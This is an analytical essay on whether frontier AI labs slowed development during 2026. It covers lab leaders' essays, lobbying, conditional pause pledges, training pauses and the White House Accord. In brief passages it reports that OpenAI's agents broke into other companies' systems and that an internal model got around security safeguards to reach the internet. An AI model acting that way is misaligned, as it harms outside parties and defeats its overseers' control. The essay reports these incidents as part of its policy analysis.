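OpenAI's chief scientist went further on 6 September, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model yet. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". (Alignment means making an AI system try to do what people would consider right.) Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until all labs had to meet shared safety standards, and said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

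The essay also describes a coordination problem from a participant's point of view. OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because Pachocki believes no lab can stay at the frontier otherwise. Yet he doesn't say that labs should collectively accelerate this research greatly. A player in either of the simple games would reason the same way if it expected its rival to race.

Pachocki gives another reason to hurry that is missing from most of the racing models. People may need very capable AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI built by someone else. If so, a lab that slows down gives up some protection as well as some profit, and slowing down is harder to justify unless the makers of the dangerous AI do it too.

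Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but by 2026 believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's argument for a slower pace also depends on researchers using the extra time well.

Amodei proposed three steps:

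1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its own employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who can check how fast a lab is moving but don't slow it down. The steps that would limit speed all require other companies or governments to act. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. That is true only if the slowdown leaves the labs' relative positions unchanged.

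### Do labs lobby for a collective slowdown?

Some people argued earlier that labs didn't want to slow down, even together. They reasoned that labs that wanted a collective slowdown but felt forced to race would lobby for rules that slowed everyone, and go as fast as they could until those rules arrived. Because they knew of no such lobbying, they concluded that labs were probably content with the pace.

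In 2026, some labs did roughly what the argument predicted. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models, and said Anthropic would back its legislative proposals with substantial funding. In July, Altman told reporters about discussions with White House officials on the "need" to pace development, according to Axios, and said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. In November, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves itself, under which a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Both companies kept releasing new models throughout.

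The earlier silence was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because a company may not lobby for something it thinks it can't get. Amodei writes that Anthropic and other safety advocates had focused on measures like transparency laws and limits on chip exports because these "felt like all that was possible".

The new evidence doesn't settle what the labs want. Testing rules and a power to block releases may slow labs down, but they don't directly limit the pace of development. Meta didn't join the call, so the industry has no single preference. Companies may also lobby differently in private. Curi and colleagues quote Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A better test would be whether the labs' lobbyists support a bill that directly limits the pace of development, once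 Congress has one to vote on.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much of the company's research AI was doing. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes its conclusion that a meaningful slowdown or pause would require "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions. An agreement among American companies alone would therefore not be enough. The labs would also need a credible way to show that they had slowed.

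A lab in a stag hunt should be willing to make such a promise. But the promise has a low expected cost if its condition is unlikely to be met. Suppose slowing down would cost a lab $10 billion, and the lab thinks there is a 2 percent chance of a worldwide agreement. The promise then has an expected cost of $200 million, while the lab gets credit for it immediately. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's statement wasn't "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). A lab can answer this suspicion by making the condition easier to meet. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could one day confirm to rivals that the company had slowed down.

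Amodei has made another promise that doesn't depend on rivals. He wrote in the November essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Only the company judges whether that condition is met, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the promise.

Labs also publish safety frameworks describing the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. In its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once committed to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that if one developer paused for safety while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe.

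OpenAI had already made its precautions depend partly on what its rivals did. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the danger. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules.

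Both changes make sense for a company that fears being the only one to hold back. A clause that lets it respond to rivals could even help preserve restraint, as the threat of retaliation does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the clause can't deter a rival that sees no danger and doesn't care what the others do. One careless lab could then lead all the others to relax their precautions, which would encourage faster development.

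### OpenAI's pause in training

After its agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training:

- **Models meant for release:** it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and expanded monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.
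- **The largest planned run:** it put its biggest reinforcement learning run on hold. The run had not resumed when OpenAI described the pause on 18 August.
- **Research on Astra and on hacking:** it kept many of these jobs paused until they could meet a tougher security standard, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. The company had pledged to stop development at that level until it had better controls.

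The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. It also reported that in mid-August, with the largest run still on hold, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Researchers clearly stayed busy, but a count of experiments doesn't show how large or useful they were, so the pause may still have slowed OpenAI's progress.

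Outsiders can estimate the cost only roughly. GPT-5 earned OpenAI a gross profit of about $500 million a month in late 2025, by the estimate given earlier. If the pause delayed a similar model by two weeks and OpenAI lost all the profit from that time, the cost would be about $230 million. The true cost could be lower because customers kept paying for older models, or higher because AI companies' revenue has grown since then.

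There is little sign that rivals gained. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after saying it would slow the model down. On 8 September it announced that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Anthropic released a new model in August, but the company's growth slowed that quarter. By the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

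This suggests that a lab can stop some of its training for a few weeks without being overtaken. A six-month pause would be much riskier, since the leading labs are usually only a few months apart.

OpenAI slowed down without waiting for a rival to do the same, but this may not contradict the prisoner's dilemma, because the danger it was dealing with was largely its own. A company whose agents break into other firms' systems risks lawsuits, prosecution and the loss of customers' trust, even if no other lab exists. The pause is therefore good evidence that a lab will slow down to avoid harm to itself, but much weaker evidence that it would do so to reduce a danger it shares with everyone else. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards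 to reach the internet.

### Which delays did companies choose?

The US government imposed some of the year's delays. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict who could use it after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) calls this "improvised regulation". These cases show that a government can slow a release quickly, but they don't show what the companies would have done on their own.

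| Company | What it held back | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks | US government |
| OpenAI | Full release of GPT-5.6 | Delayed, then restricted | US government |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI, after an incident |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until at least 18 August | OpenAI, after an incident |
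| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Anthropic |

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest case of a lab slowing down by choice. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining the model in January instead of November, to allow time to protect its weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers.

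Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But the delay may slow progress by less than six weeks. If Anthropic's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, the company will have about 17 percent more when the run begins than it had six weeks earlier. During the delay, it can also use reinforcement learning to improve the models it has already pretrained.

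Google showed no sign of following. The day before Amodei's announcement, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited the latest advance in its Gemini models to AI's role in improving itself. OpenAI proposed limits on capability the same day as Amodei's essay, but those limits won't slow development until labs adopt them.

### Why would a lab delay on its own?

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the company announced the delay. Investors may have thought that a more secure model would be worth more, or that the new laws Amodei was asking for would hold back Anthropic's competitors. Rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking had also spread over the weekend. One morning's trading can't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the idea that shareholders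 always demand speed.

Anthropic also had its reputation to protect. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on AI that builds its own successors. If a lab's best researchers care about safety, losing them may harm the lab more than a delay would.

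Amodei believes that this kind of pressure can spread good practices through the industry, and calls the process a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. He concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

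Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. The larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which draws its rivals into the race. Competition for researchers could therefore speed up AI development even as it makes labs more careful.

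Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to do what it thought was right. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it had less choice than it seemed. The November delay is easier to check than most of these claims because Anthropic has named a date and a minimum length. An embedded evaluator could confirm whether Anthropic held off pretraining until January.

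### The White House Accord

The labs' main collective act of the year set no limit on speed. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under this two-page agreement, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

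1. Internal controls monitor what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

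The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

A lab could satisfy all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. In Gan's model, audits without a speed limit lead labs to go faster. The Accord also doesn't change the payoffs much, because moral disapproval is the only penalty for breaking it.

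The signatories gave up little that they hadn't already accepted. In July, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had written that everyone at the frontier agreed on the need for outside testing. The Accord may still be useful later, because outside auditors who already know a lab's systems could check whether it was complying with a speed limit, if the companies ever agreed on one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

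On the day of the signing, OpenAI also launched products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could relieve some of the pressure to grow, but Basu notes that OpenAI was seeking its $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay did little to limit its funding.

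The companies also kept releasing models. By the end of November, OpenAI had followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2. In October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta still planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for the year. A data centre is harder to cancel than a training run, which a lab can postpone in a day. The new chips will make later runs faster even if the lab has postponed earlier ones.
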